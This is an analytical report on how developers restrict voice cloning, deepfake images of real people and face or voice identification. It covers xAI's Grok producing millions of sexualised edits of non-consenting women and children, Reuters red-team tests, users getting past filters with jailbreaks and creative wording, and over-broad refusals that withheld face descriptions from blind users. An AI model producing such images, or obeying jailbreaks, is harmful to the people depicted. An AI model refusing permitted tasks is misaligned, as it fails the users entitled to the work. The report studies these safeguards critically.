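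The consent recording meets the first of OpenAI's 2024 conditions reasonably well. OpenAI's documentation for the service does not mention a no-go list. OpenAI may run one without describing it, and a famous person's voice should fail the consent check anyway. But the list was meant to be a separate safeguard, and it would matter most when the consent check wrongly approved a voice.

OpenAI has also opened a less risky version to every API customer. Customers can describe a voice's qualities, such as pitch, accent and pace, and GPT-Live will speak in a new voice that fits the description. This requires no recording or consent. OpenAI prohibits children's voices and tells customers not to ask for a named person or a fictional character. It makes sense to restrict this feature less, because a few sentences of description carry far less information about a particular person's voice than a recording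 does. A private individual is probably quite safe from this feature, but a celebrity with a very distinctive voice may be less so, and OpenAI warns that the voices may not be unique.

### What OpenAI and xAI require

xAI offers voice cloning to many more people. A user records about a minute of speech in xAI's web console and has a working copy in under two minutes, as The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech* reported. The announcement, xAI's *Custom Voices*, describes two checks. The user first reads a passphrase aloud, and software transcribes it and compares the words in real time. The system then computes a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds, for both the passphrase and the longer recording, and compares the two. According to xAI, this makes it impossible to clone someone else's voice or to use an existing recording.

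Both companies therefore check what the speaker says and whether the two recordings match. The main difference is who can get that far.

| Requirement | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can clone a voice | Eligible customers, through the sales team | Console users; creation through the API needs an Enterprise plan |
| Spoken check | A fixed consent sentence, sent as a recording | A passphrase, checked live in the console |
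| Speaker match | Yes | Yes, in the console |
| Longest sample | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Voices allowed | 20 per organisation | 30 per team |
| Location | No limit given | United States, except Illinois |

xAI gives no reason for leaving out Illinois, but the state has an unusually strict law on biometric data, and that law covers voiceprints.

The live passphrase is arguably the stronger test, since OpenAI accepts an uploaded consent recording. OpenAI's customer check may make up for this, because an impostor would also need an approved account. Neither company publishes how often its check accepts the wrong person, so it is hard to say which arrangement stops more abuse. A voice match also doesn't show that the speaker understood the sentence or felt free to refuse.

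xAI's API is less clear. The announcement states that every custom voice goes through both checks, but the technical documentation, also titled xAI's *Custom Voices*, lists the audio file as the only thing an Enterprise customer must send, and it describes no passphrase. xAI may verify consent in some other way for these customers, perhaps by contract. If it doesn't, the restriction on that route is a check on the customer and not on the speaker. A downloadable voice model lacks even that.

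The consent checks also exclude some of the people who would benefit most from voice cloning. xAI advertises its service for people who have lost the ability to speak, yet its console requires them to read a passphrase aloud and doesn't accept old recordings. OpenAI also requires a spoken consent sentence, which creates the same problem. The young patient in the 2024 preview had lost her fluent speech, and her doctors worked from an old video, so she would probably fail both companies' standard checks today. Someone who expects to lose their voice can record it in advance, but anyone who has already lost it would need an exception, such as consent through a doctor or relative, and neither company's instructions describe one.

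## Restricting images and video of real people

An image model can produce someone's likeness from a single photograph, and for a famous person, a name may be enough. Developers limit this in four ways that are easy to confuse: by blocking all image output, uploads of real faces, pictures of named people, or edits that make a real person look undressed or sexual.

### What each gate stops

OpenAI withheld GPT-4o's image output from all users for ten months. A developer that does this doesn't have to judge any pictures, but it also blocks harmless uses. Withholding image output from only some accounts blocks fewer of those uses. xAI did this in January 2026, when it took the image tool of its chatbot Grok away from non-paying users on X.

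An upload gate is software that rejects a user's picture if it detects a realistic human face. This protects private people well, because a model can't draw someone from their name if it has had no photograph of them to work from. It does less for celebrities, whose faces the model may have learned in training. OpenAI had this rule for its image generator DALL·E 2 when it opened the tool to testers in April 2022. It lifted the ban that September, saying it had improved its filters against sexual, political and violent images. Users had asked to try out hairstyles on themselves and edit family photos.

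A block on named people usually checks the text of the request. It covers public figures, whom an upload gate protects least, but it doesn't protect a private person whose photograph the user uploads. It can also miss a celebrity whom the user describes without naming. OpenAI has moved away from blocking named people since DALL·E 3, as its opt-out list for public figures shows.

Google's API for its Imagen image models and Veo video models has a broader setting, called personGeneration, that lets app developers allow no people, adults only, or people of any age. Google has withheld the last option in some regions, including the European Union. The setting covers invented people as well as real ones, so blocking people is more practical for a furniture shop's app than for a film studio's. The setting mainly protects developers from misuse by their own users. Someone building an app to undress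 people would set it to allow people, and Google would have to catch the abuse with its other filters.

A block on sexualised edits is the hardest of the four to build. The photograph is usually harmless, and the words of the request often are too, since many people have legitimate reasons to ask for a picture of a bikini. The system has to judge the photograph and the request together, and it has no way to check whether the person in the photograph agreed. A developer can refuse all such edits of real people, including some that the person wanted, or build a way to collect consent.

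### How ChatGPT Images 2.0 checks a picture

OpenAI relies mostly on content checks for its current line of image models. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that, without safeguards, the new model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, including sexual and political ones. Classifiers first check the request and can refuse it before it reaches the image model. A separate model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, then checks any text and pictures going into the generator, as well as the finished image before the user sees it.

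An edit of a stranger's photograph therefore has to pass checks on the prompt, the uploaded photograph and the result. Checking the result matters most for sexualised edits, because only the result shows how the edit depicts the person.

OpenAI tested this with prompts written to produce forbidden images. It let the model generate the images, had an AI grader judge each one ten times, and then determined which of the forbidden images each check would have caught. The model has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons and can search the web before it generates an image.

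| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The safeguards missed one in eight forbidden images in thinking mode and only one in 26 in instant mode. But thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden images, because OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe one. As a result, a forbidden image got through on about 0.9% of attempts in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode.

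In instant mode, the second check caught most of the bad images that the first missed. If the two checks failed independently, about 2.9% of bad images would get past both (12.7% × 22.8%). In fact 3.9% did, so the checks share some blind spots but not many.

A 0.9% success rate is low for one attempt, but a persistent user can try many times. Someone who made 100 attempts as effective as OpenAI's test prompts would have roughly a 58% chance of at least one success, if each attempt were independent and OpenAI did not suspend the account first. OpenAI monitors for repeated misuse. It also puts an invisible watermark in each image, which helps trace fakes but doesn't prevent them.

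The test covered every category OpenAI tracks, including violence and sexual content, and the company does not give a separate result for real people. It also does not say how many acceptable requests the checks blocked.

### Grok before any limit

xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, took the opposite approach with Grok. It added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content in the summer of 2025. In December it gave all users image generation and editing, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. Grok also has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owned. Users could ask that account to alter someone's photograph, and it would post the result for everyone to see.

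Image requests to Grok surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in The New York Times. Many users were asking Grok to undress women and children.

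There are four estimates of how much of this output was sexual. Conger and colleagues published their own count and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published an earlier sample in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports results from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who followed the account for 24 hours.

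| Who counted | Period | Method | Share that was sexual | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Analysis of over 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire | None given |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Analysis of the account's posts | 85% | About 6,700 an hour |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models on 525,000 images, with some checked by hand | At least 41%, women only | 1.8 million |
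| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | About 65% | Just over 3 million |

The shares differ partly because the definitions differ. The Times counted only images of women and chose a cautious figure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Oh measured a single day, when the share may have been unusually high.

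The Center's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days is less certain than its total, because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

None of these methods could directly establish whether the people pictured had consented. Some of the pictures will have shown invented people, or users who wanted to see themselves in a bikini. But the requests to undress strangers and the complaints from the women in the photographs were public. The scale was also far greater than on the specialist sites. Oh found that the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour.

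### What xAI restricted, and where

xAI first limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date the change to 8 January, and Grok's account announced it the next day. The number of images fell significantly, as one would expect after most users lost the tool.

Subscribers who kept the feature could still use it to undress people in images. The company had their card details and could in theory identify them, but the deepfakes expert Henry Ajder told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. One woman whose photographs users had altered said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The British government complained that the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". These critics were right about the design, because xAI had changed who could use the feature but not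 what it did. The limit also didn't cover Grok's website, which continued to make extremely graphic images for free, according to a timeline by Futurism that cites WIRED.

On 14 January the company added a restriction on content. It said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for paying users, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The company also promised to block such images in places where they are illegal, according to PBS. Conger and colleagues found that the account then didn't respond to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new restriction didn't apply to Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

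*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), a follow-up by AI Forensics, is the best evidence of an improvement on X. The share of the account's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The company announced its block on revealing edits only on the 14th, so the announcement can't explain the whole fall. Limiting the tool to subscribers would reduce the number of images but not necessarily the share that were sexual. The most likely explanation is that the company had begun filtering requests before it said so, though subscribers may also have asked for different things, particularly once their names and payment cards were attached to the requests.

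AI Forensics also found that Grok's website and app could produce full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit content than the account on X had been posting. On 19 January, it examined 2,000 user conversations and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Desmarais in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. Some of the people in Grok's output that day appeared to be minors. When Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, asked Grok for a sexual image the next day, the chatbot refused and responded that nobody could reliably make such pictures with it any more. That response is poor evidence, because a chatbot's statements about how well its own safeguards work are unreliable.

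The fall in public posts helped, because a picture posted under a woman's own photograph reaches her and her followers at once and shows other users what they can ask for. But researchers could count Grok's images only because the account posted them in public. Nobody outside the company can say how many people switched to the app or the website, so the numbers from X don't show how much abuse remained.

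### The Reuters tests

Reuters tested Grok for *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on 3 February. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for versions in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, using invented stories in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the full results.

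In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. The reporters did not use jailbreaks. One sent a photograph of "my friend's sister", admitted not having asked her permission, and received a picture of a woman in a purple bikini.

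The second round took place on 27 and 28 January, after Reuters had asked the company for comment. Grok fulfilled 29 of 43 requests (67%). Reuters could not tell whether the company had changed something, and the samples are too small to be sure, because a difference at least this large between the rounds would occur by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed.

Reuters gave OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama the same or nearly the same prompts as Grok, and all three declined every one, usually with a warning about consent. Grok responded that a request was inappropriate in only seven cases. Its other failures to comply included error messages, no response, and pictures of people who looked nothing like the person in the photograph.

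The reporters didn't test how Grok handled requests for full nudity or explicit sexual acts. Their tests also don't show that the filter on public posts had failed, and Reuters agreed that the public flood of images had stopped. Three competitors refused the same requests, so the problem was technically avoidable. The promised block by location had gaps, since Grok fulfilled a request from a reporter in London, although a lawyer told Reuters that people in Britain can be prosecuted for creating such images.

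### What later checks found

Nobody seems to have repeated the January counts with the same method, so the later evidence shows that abuse continued but not how common it was. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that the new safeguards stopped some of the more obvious requests, but creative wording still worked. An NBC News review, reprinted by the site NBC News Clone, found dozens of sexualised AI images of real women that users had posted to X over one month. Such images were therefore still appearing on X months after the pledge, though dozens in a month is far fewer than thousands an hour, even allowing for the smaller search.

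In June 2026, WIRED reported on its review of hundreds of public links to content made with Grok Imagine, xAI's separate tool for images and video. Dozens led to sexualised images or videos of women, some photorealistic, including several celebrities and at least one politician, according to a summary by AI Directory. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) notes that xAI removed the links WIRED had found. Removing them did not limit the tool's ability to make more such content. Because WIRED reviewed only public links, its sample missed anything users kept private.

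Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the January statements about safeguards were false or misleading because users could still make the images through the separate app and website. It also says the company was slow to act when users openly traded jailbreaks, and that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent". AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports the company's reply that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics", punishes accounts and has sued some users itself. The lawsuits draw heavily on press investigations, so they don't independently confirm those investigations' findings. If Virginia wins, a company that announces a restriction on one product but leaves the same feature available in another could be liable for misleading its customers.

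### Seedance 2.0: from a ban on faces to an identity check

ByteDance, like xAI, started with the feature fully open, but it restricted Seedance 2.0 within three days, after Pan Tianhong's demonstration. The model had generated his voice, his office and a view of his body from behind that was not in the photograph. Jimeng's operators announced their ban on lifelike reference images the day he posted the video, calling it an urgent change based on user feedback, according to TechNode.

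That was an upload gate, and it blocked a user's own face along with everyone else's, so an actor or teacher who wanted to appear in their own film lost the feature too. The avatar check, which requires a live recording of the user's face and voice, restored that option. Sixth Tone reported the narrower block on celebrity faces after the official launch later that week. The two outlets may therefore be describing successive stages, in which a check on whose face it was replaced a ban on every real face.

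The replacement suits the problem better than a full ban or a paywall. Like the consent recordings for cloned voices, it ties the likeness to the person using it, whereas a subscription shows only that someone paid. It still depends on the software recognising a live person, and neither outlet gives an error rate. It also excludes people who have agreed to appear in someone else's film but don't have an account.

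An upload gate also can't stop a user from typing a famous name. During the testing period, clips spread of people playing basketball with LeBron James, as did AI-made fight scenes with the Hong Kong actor Stephen Chow. Chow's agent publicly questioned whether the fight scenes infringed the actor's rights. If the model could generate these men's likenesses from its training alone, ByteDance would also need to filter names or the finished video.

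### What the EU ban requires

After the outcry over Grok, EU lawmakers and member states agreed to ban AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported in May. The ban, which amends the EU's AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

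The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bars providers, the companies that put a system on the market, from offering any system whose purpose is to make such material without consent. A general image tool is illegal only if its design makes the forbidden output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that output and to correct observed or reported misuse.

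According to the law's explanatory text, the ban should therefore not stop providers from developing the technical ability to make such images, and its application depends on whether users can readily get them. The text lists optional measures that cover most of the safeguards used in this field: cleaning the training data, training refusals, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. A provider's measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

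That standard sets no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's checks, which missed 27 of 685 forbidden images (3.9%) in instant mode, would count as reliable prevention. A regulator would probably compare a company with its competitors, which would be awkward for any provider whose tool complies with requests that the others all refuse. Providers also have a duty to correct misuse. One that learns of a working jailbreak has to respond, although its obligations depend partly on how it released the system, and the regulation gives open-source releases as an example.

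A system built to make intimate images of real people can stay on the market if it reliably collects and demonstrates the consent of the person shown. Medical simulations and virtual fitting rooms can also remain legal, and edits to an existing intimate picture can too if they do not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown.

The ban covers less than the Grok scandal might suggest. It defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and it leaves out realistic pictures in which none of these are visible. It would therefore not cover most bikini edits of adults, including the purple bikini in the Reuters test, or many of the pictures that researchers counted in January. It would cover the nudity and sexual acts that AI Forensics found on Grok's app and website where they showed an identifiable person who had not consented.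 A rule based on visible body parts is easier to enforce than one based on what is humiliating, but it leaves companies to decide whether to allow the edits that made up much of the flood on X.

Deployers, the businesses and others who use a system professionally, violate the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making the banned material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so a person who makes a fake for personal use is subject to criminal law instead.

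National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Larger companies face the higher of these figures and small ones the lower, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The threat is therefore weakest against tiny operators with little revenue, and many undressing sites may fit that description. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

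Nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban began, according to research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned. The other site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The ten sites drew over 38 million visits worldwide in October, including more than six million from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A first-day check can't show whether enforcement will work. Regulators don't need to assess these sites' safeguards before acting, because the sites exist to make the banned images, but reaching operators who may be outside Europe is harder. The Commission has begun with the companies that lead users to the sites, and has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep such apps off their services.

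## Refusing to identify people from faces and voices

A model that accepts photographs or speech can harm people who are pictured or recorded by identifying them to a stranger. Developers have mostly responded by training such models not to name anyone from a face or voice alone.

OpenAI ran into the problem during its pilot with Be My Eyes, before it let the public send pictures to GPT-4. The two companies built Be My AI, which describes photographs users take with their phones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it between March and early August 2023. By September the group had grown to 16,000 and was requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

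Some testers complained about mistakes, such as the model confidently describing a menu item that did not exist. Others complained about faces, which OpenAI's system sometimes blurred or left out of its descriptions for privacy reasons. Be My Eyes explained this to users that September in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) and warned that the app might refuse some pictures of people altogether while the companies looked for a solution.

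Without descriptions of faces, the testers found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos and social media, and they missed detail in films and other media. One tester who did get descriptions of relatives, including some who had died, called the experience "incredible".

### Describing a face and naming its owner

A system can describe a woman in a picture as older, with grey hair, glasses and a broad smile, using only the picture itself. To name her, it also needs a record that links her face to her name, either in a database or in what the model learned during training. The description gives a blind user roughly what any sighted stranger could see, while the name can lead to her employer and home address.

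Be My Eyes asked only for descriptions of faces. It told users that identification raised complicated legal issues that would take longer to settle. OpenAI accepted the distinction between describing and identifying people, and said it was designing safeguards that would let the app describe faces without naming anyone. It also hoped "someday" to let blind people identify others as sighted people do.

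The comparison with sighted people does not settle whom a tool should identify. Sighted people recognise those they have met or seen before, so a tool that recognised a blind user's friends would give the user a similar ability, but one that named everyone in a train carriage would give the user far more than sight does.

When image input arrived in late September 2023, the public version of GPT-4 declined to name even famous people and would not say whether two pictures showed the same person, according to Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition*. Refusing to compare pictures makes sense as a privacy measure, because matching a stranger to a labelled photograph identifies them just as well as naming them. But it also prevents a blind user from checking whether the person in a new picture is a friend whose photograph they already have.

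OpenAI also limited the model's descriptions of people by training it to refuse most questions about sensitive traits and not to make guesses that a picture cannot support, such as what job a woman has or which of several people is most dangerous.

### What OpenAI's face test measured

OpenAI tested the refusals on pictures of celebrities, politicians and other public servants, and people it called semi-private or private. The pictures of public figures came from existing research datasets, including two of celebrity faces and one of members of the US Congress. For the semi-private and private groups, OpenAI used photographs of employees. The model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone, and OpenAI reported that it could "steer" the model's accuracy to 0%.

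In OpenAI's accuracy tests, the model had to choose the right answer from five options, so even a model that had never seen any of these people would score about 20% by guessing at random. A score of zero is therefore a sign that the model was not really answering the question, as one would expect after training it to refuse. The score can't show that the model no longer knew whose faces these were.

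To find out whether the model had lost the knowledge, a tester would have to run a version without the refusals and compare its score with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4 learned from a large collection of text and images from the internet, which very likely included many captioned pictures of celebrities. Later training taught it to withhold the names, which leaves a latent capability to identify people, at least famous ones. For the employees, the model may have had little to withhold, since few of them would have appeared often in its training data under their names. OpenAI gave one result for all the groups together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the success came from people the model could not have named anyway.

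The remaining 2% matters less than it would for requests for dangerous recipes, because the model's answers in those cases were apparently wrong or contained no name. A wrong name can still hurt someone if the picture shows a suspected thief and the user believes the answer.

### Recognising a speaker

GPT-4o raised the same problem for sound. OpenAI limited the model's own speech to approved voices and also trained it not to identify people by their voices. The company was most concerned about private individuals, obscure recordings of public figures, and surveillance.

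The rule has an exception that makes it harder to teach. If a random person recites "four score and seven years ago", GPT-4o should identify the line as Abraham Lincoln's, because the words give the answer. If a celebrity reads out an ordinary sentence, the model should refuse, because only the voice could give the answer. OpenAI therefore tested both kinds of request:

| What the model should do | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
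|---|---|---|
| Refuse to identify the voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Comply and name the source of the quotation | 0.70 | 0.83 |

After the training, GPT-4o wrongly tried to identify someone in 2% of the requests it should have refused, down from 17%. A model can get a high refusal score by refusing everything, so the improvement in the second row is important evidence that GPT-4o learned to tell those requests from harmless ones. It still failed on about one in six of the harmless requests.

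OpenAI also distinguished between describing a voice and judging the speaker. GPT-4o may say, with a hedge, that someone sounds British, but it should refuse to estimate their intelligence. Training raised the share of such questions it handled correctly from 60% to 84%.

Outside testing suggests that GPT-4o's refusals are less consistent than these scores imply. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the October 2024 version of the model on a large set of audio tasks. Two of the tasks involved judging whether two clips had the same speaker, and GPT-4o tended to refuse one and answer the other. The researchers suspect that the wording of the instructions made the difference, and they suggest elsewhere that recording quality may also affect refusals. Neither task requires naming the speaker, so answering doesn't necessarily break OpenAI's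 rule. But a refusal that depends on phrasing is a weak privacy protection, and OpenAI's 98% score applies only to requests like the ones in its own test.

The model also refused tasks that seem to threaten nobody's privacy, such as counting the speakers in a recording. It nearly always declined to judge whether audio was fake, and scored 1.57%, 0% and 0% on three such tests. Each test had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored around 50%. As in OpenAI's face test, the low accuracy results from the refusals. Lin and colleagues did not try to get round the safeguards, so how well the model could detect fake audio is unknown.

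### Services that check the customer

Companies that sell face recognition as a service restrict access to it. They can't train it to refuse everyone, because customers are paying for identification. For the celebrity recognition service that Shevlane describes, Google checked customers, and the service recognized only a fixed list of faces, so even a customer who lied to get approval could not use it to name a private person.

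In June 2022, Microsoft instead began requiring new customers to apply before using the recognition functions of its Azure Face service. They had to state their purpose, and Microsoft approved only certain uses. Anyone could still use the service to detect whether a picture contains a face. Customers supply the faces to match, such as those of their own staff, so Microsoft can't rely on a fixed list of famous people and depends more on vetting customers.

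A model trained to refuse to identify people can still do so on any given request, but it is a general model and may not know who the person is. A permission check blocks every customer without approval, but a customer approved by mistake gets a tool built to identify people accurately and can use it thousands of times.

The source of the face collection matters as much as who is searching it. A reader who commented on Understanding AI's article proposed a legal rule that would let users match faces against their own collections but allow only police with a warrant to search a collection that came with the app. Google Photos already groups the faces in a user's own library. *Meta reportedly wants to add face recognition to smart glasses* describes glasses for blind people, made by the company Envision, that recognise someone only after the wearer has photographed and named them. That design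 comes close to what a sighted person can do.

| System | Whose faces it may match | Who may use that function | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with image input, 2023 | Nobody's | Nobody | Trained refusal |
| Google's celebrity recognition | A set list of celebrities | Approved customers | Permission check and fixed list |
| Microsoft's Azure Face | People the customer adds | Approved customers | Permission check |
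| Envision's glasses | People the wearer has photographed and named | Any wearer | No outside database |
| Clearview AI | People in billions of images from the web | Law enforcement | Legal settlement |

One company's decision to withhold face recognition can achieve little if another company builds it, as Clearview AI did. Google's then chairman, Eric Schmidt, said of the technology in 2011, "We built that technology, and we withheld it." Microsoft and Amazon stopped offering theirs to police in 2020. Clearview, a start-up whose founder admitted he was no expert, built its product from published research. Kashmir Hill, the journalist who revealed the company's existence, told Understanding AI that the algorithm had become fairly easy to get and that the database set Clearview apart. The company said it had collected 30 billion images, some from the payment app Venmo, which for years showed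 users' names and photographs in a public feed.

This is a simple case of substitution. If GPT-4 refuses to identify someone from a photo of their face, the user can turn to a face search engine instead, and by 2023 other start-ups were offering such searches to the public.

### The laws behind the refusals

Clearview stopped selling to private customers because of an Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act. The act requires a company to get a person's written consent before it collects a scan of their face geometry or a voiceprint, and lets people sue if it doesn't. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the act in 2020. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its service to individual customers anywhere in the United States.

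Consent requirements are hard for a chatbot developer to meet, because strangers in users' photographs haven't agreed to the terms of service and the developer has no way to ask them. A company can avoid much of the legal risk by never offering to match faces. It is less clear whether a general model collects biometric data, as the law defines it, when it describes a picture without computing or storing a separate faceprint.

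The possible damages are large enough to influence a product decision. In September 2026, parents in Illinois and California proposed a class action against Meta over face recognition software for its glasses. They seek $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. At the lower rate, one violation for each of a million people would cost $1 billion. Meta calls the suit meritless. It previously settled an Illinois class action for $650 million in 2020 and a Texas case over biometric data for $1.4 billion.

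European Union data protection law treats biometric data used to identify someone as a special category, which companies generally can't process without explicit consent or another narrow justification. The EU's AI Act also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.

It is hard to measure how much of the developers' caution comes from these laws. Be My Eyes told its users that it and OpenAI had to follow an "emerging patchwork" of national and international rules, and OpenAI cited both law and bias as reasons for care with faces. Facebook closed its face recognition feature in 2021, the year after the Illinois settlement. Schmidt's remark is much older than both events, so the law can't be the only reason for caution. But legal pressure has a clear advantage over voluntary restraint because it also reached Clearview.

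### Identifying someone without the face

A model that refuses to recognise faces can still use the rest of the picture. A name badge, a numbered football shirt or a caption can identify someone directly. A recognisable street can show where they live, and a web search can connect the place with a name.

In 2023, OpenAI used public datasets to measure GPT-4's ability to work out where a photograph was taken. It found that in most cases the model could get no further than the city, which made it unlikely that someone could find a person's precise location "via the model alone". That qualification now matters more than the result, because developers have since given their models web search and tools for examining an image closely. In April 2025, users of OpenAI's o3 model, which had both, posted examples of it locating ordinary-looking photographs. The city-level limit measured on GPT-4 therefore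 can't be assumed to hold for current models.

*Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures identification from a scene more directly, although it was designed to test whether models notice when someone has altered a famous photograph. In one part of the study, the researchers took 132 well-known pictures of public figures, replaced the person's face with a synthetic one, left the rest of the scene in place, and asked models who was in the picture. Some models still named the original person most of the time, in up to 72.7% of responses. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, did so in 62.1%.

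The models could not have got those names from the faces, because the faces did not belong to real people. They recognised the composition, clothing and setting of a picture they had probably seen many times in training. A gate that blurred or ignored every face would not have prevented this. However, the result applies to famous photographs, and a model would have no such memory of a private person's holiday picture. Private people are more at risk from legible text, recognisable places and copies of the same picture elsewhere online.

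A developer can try to write a rule that covers both face and context. In 2024, Anthropic published instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that told it to respond as if it were completely face blind. Claude was not to name anyone from their face or mention details it could get only by recognising them. If the user supplied a name, Claude could discuss that person without confirming that the picture showed them. The rule keeps the model useful for someone who already knows who is in the photograph, but it relies on the model following an instruction to withhold information it still has.

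A stricter rule against inferring identity from anything would prevent a model from reading a name badge aloud, which a blind person at a conference might badly want. OpenAI chose the looser rule for speech, as its Lincoln example shows, so GPT-4o may identify a speaker from the words but not from the voice.

By 2026 some models would identify people from their faces alone. Bao and colleagues used named people in their edited images only if Kimi-K3 could identify them from a portrait with no surrounding scene, so that model evidently names public figures on request. The researchers also showed models a face alone and asked whether it belonged to a particular person, which is close to the question the public GPT-4 refused in 2023. Anyone can download Kimi-K3, so a user who wants a celebrity's name does not need to get around another company's refusal.

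### Face recognition in smart glasses

Glasses with a camera make identification more tempting and more intrusive, because the wearer can film a stranger without taking out a phone. In 2024 two Harvard students combined Meta's Ray-Ban glasses with face recognition and public databases to find strangers' names, addresses, phone numbers and relatives. Meta had not offered any such feature; the students built it from separate parts.

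The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning its own version, known inside the company as Name Tag. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), engineers had considered one form that would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms and another that would go further. *Meta Reportedly Eyeing Facial Recognition for Smart Glasses* (Carey, 2026) reported that an internal memo from May 2025 favoured launching during a "dynamic political environment", when groups likely to attack the feature would be busy elsewhere. That condition for releasing the feature has nothing to do with whether it is safe.

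EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, asked federal and state regulators to keep the feature off the market. Three senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in March. They accepted that face recognition might offer real benefits to blind users but questioned whether Meta could be trusted with it, according to a summary of the letter from Senator Edward Markey's office, *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology* (2026).

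*Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* recounts that WIRED found the code in the glasses' companion app while Meta was still publicly "thinking through" the idea. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. Meta had not switched the feature on, but most of the system was already in the app. It turned each face into 2,048 numbers and compared them with entries in a database on the phone, according to virtual.reality.news. An outside researcher added a face to that database, and the app produced a "Person recognized" alert when the same face appeared again.

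So Meta had already put a working function on people's phones and was withholding it with little more than a switch that it controlled. The database was also set up to receive updates from Meta, so the company could decide whose faces the glasses recognized, whereas Envision's design leaves that choice to the wearer.

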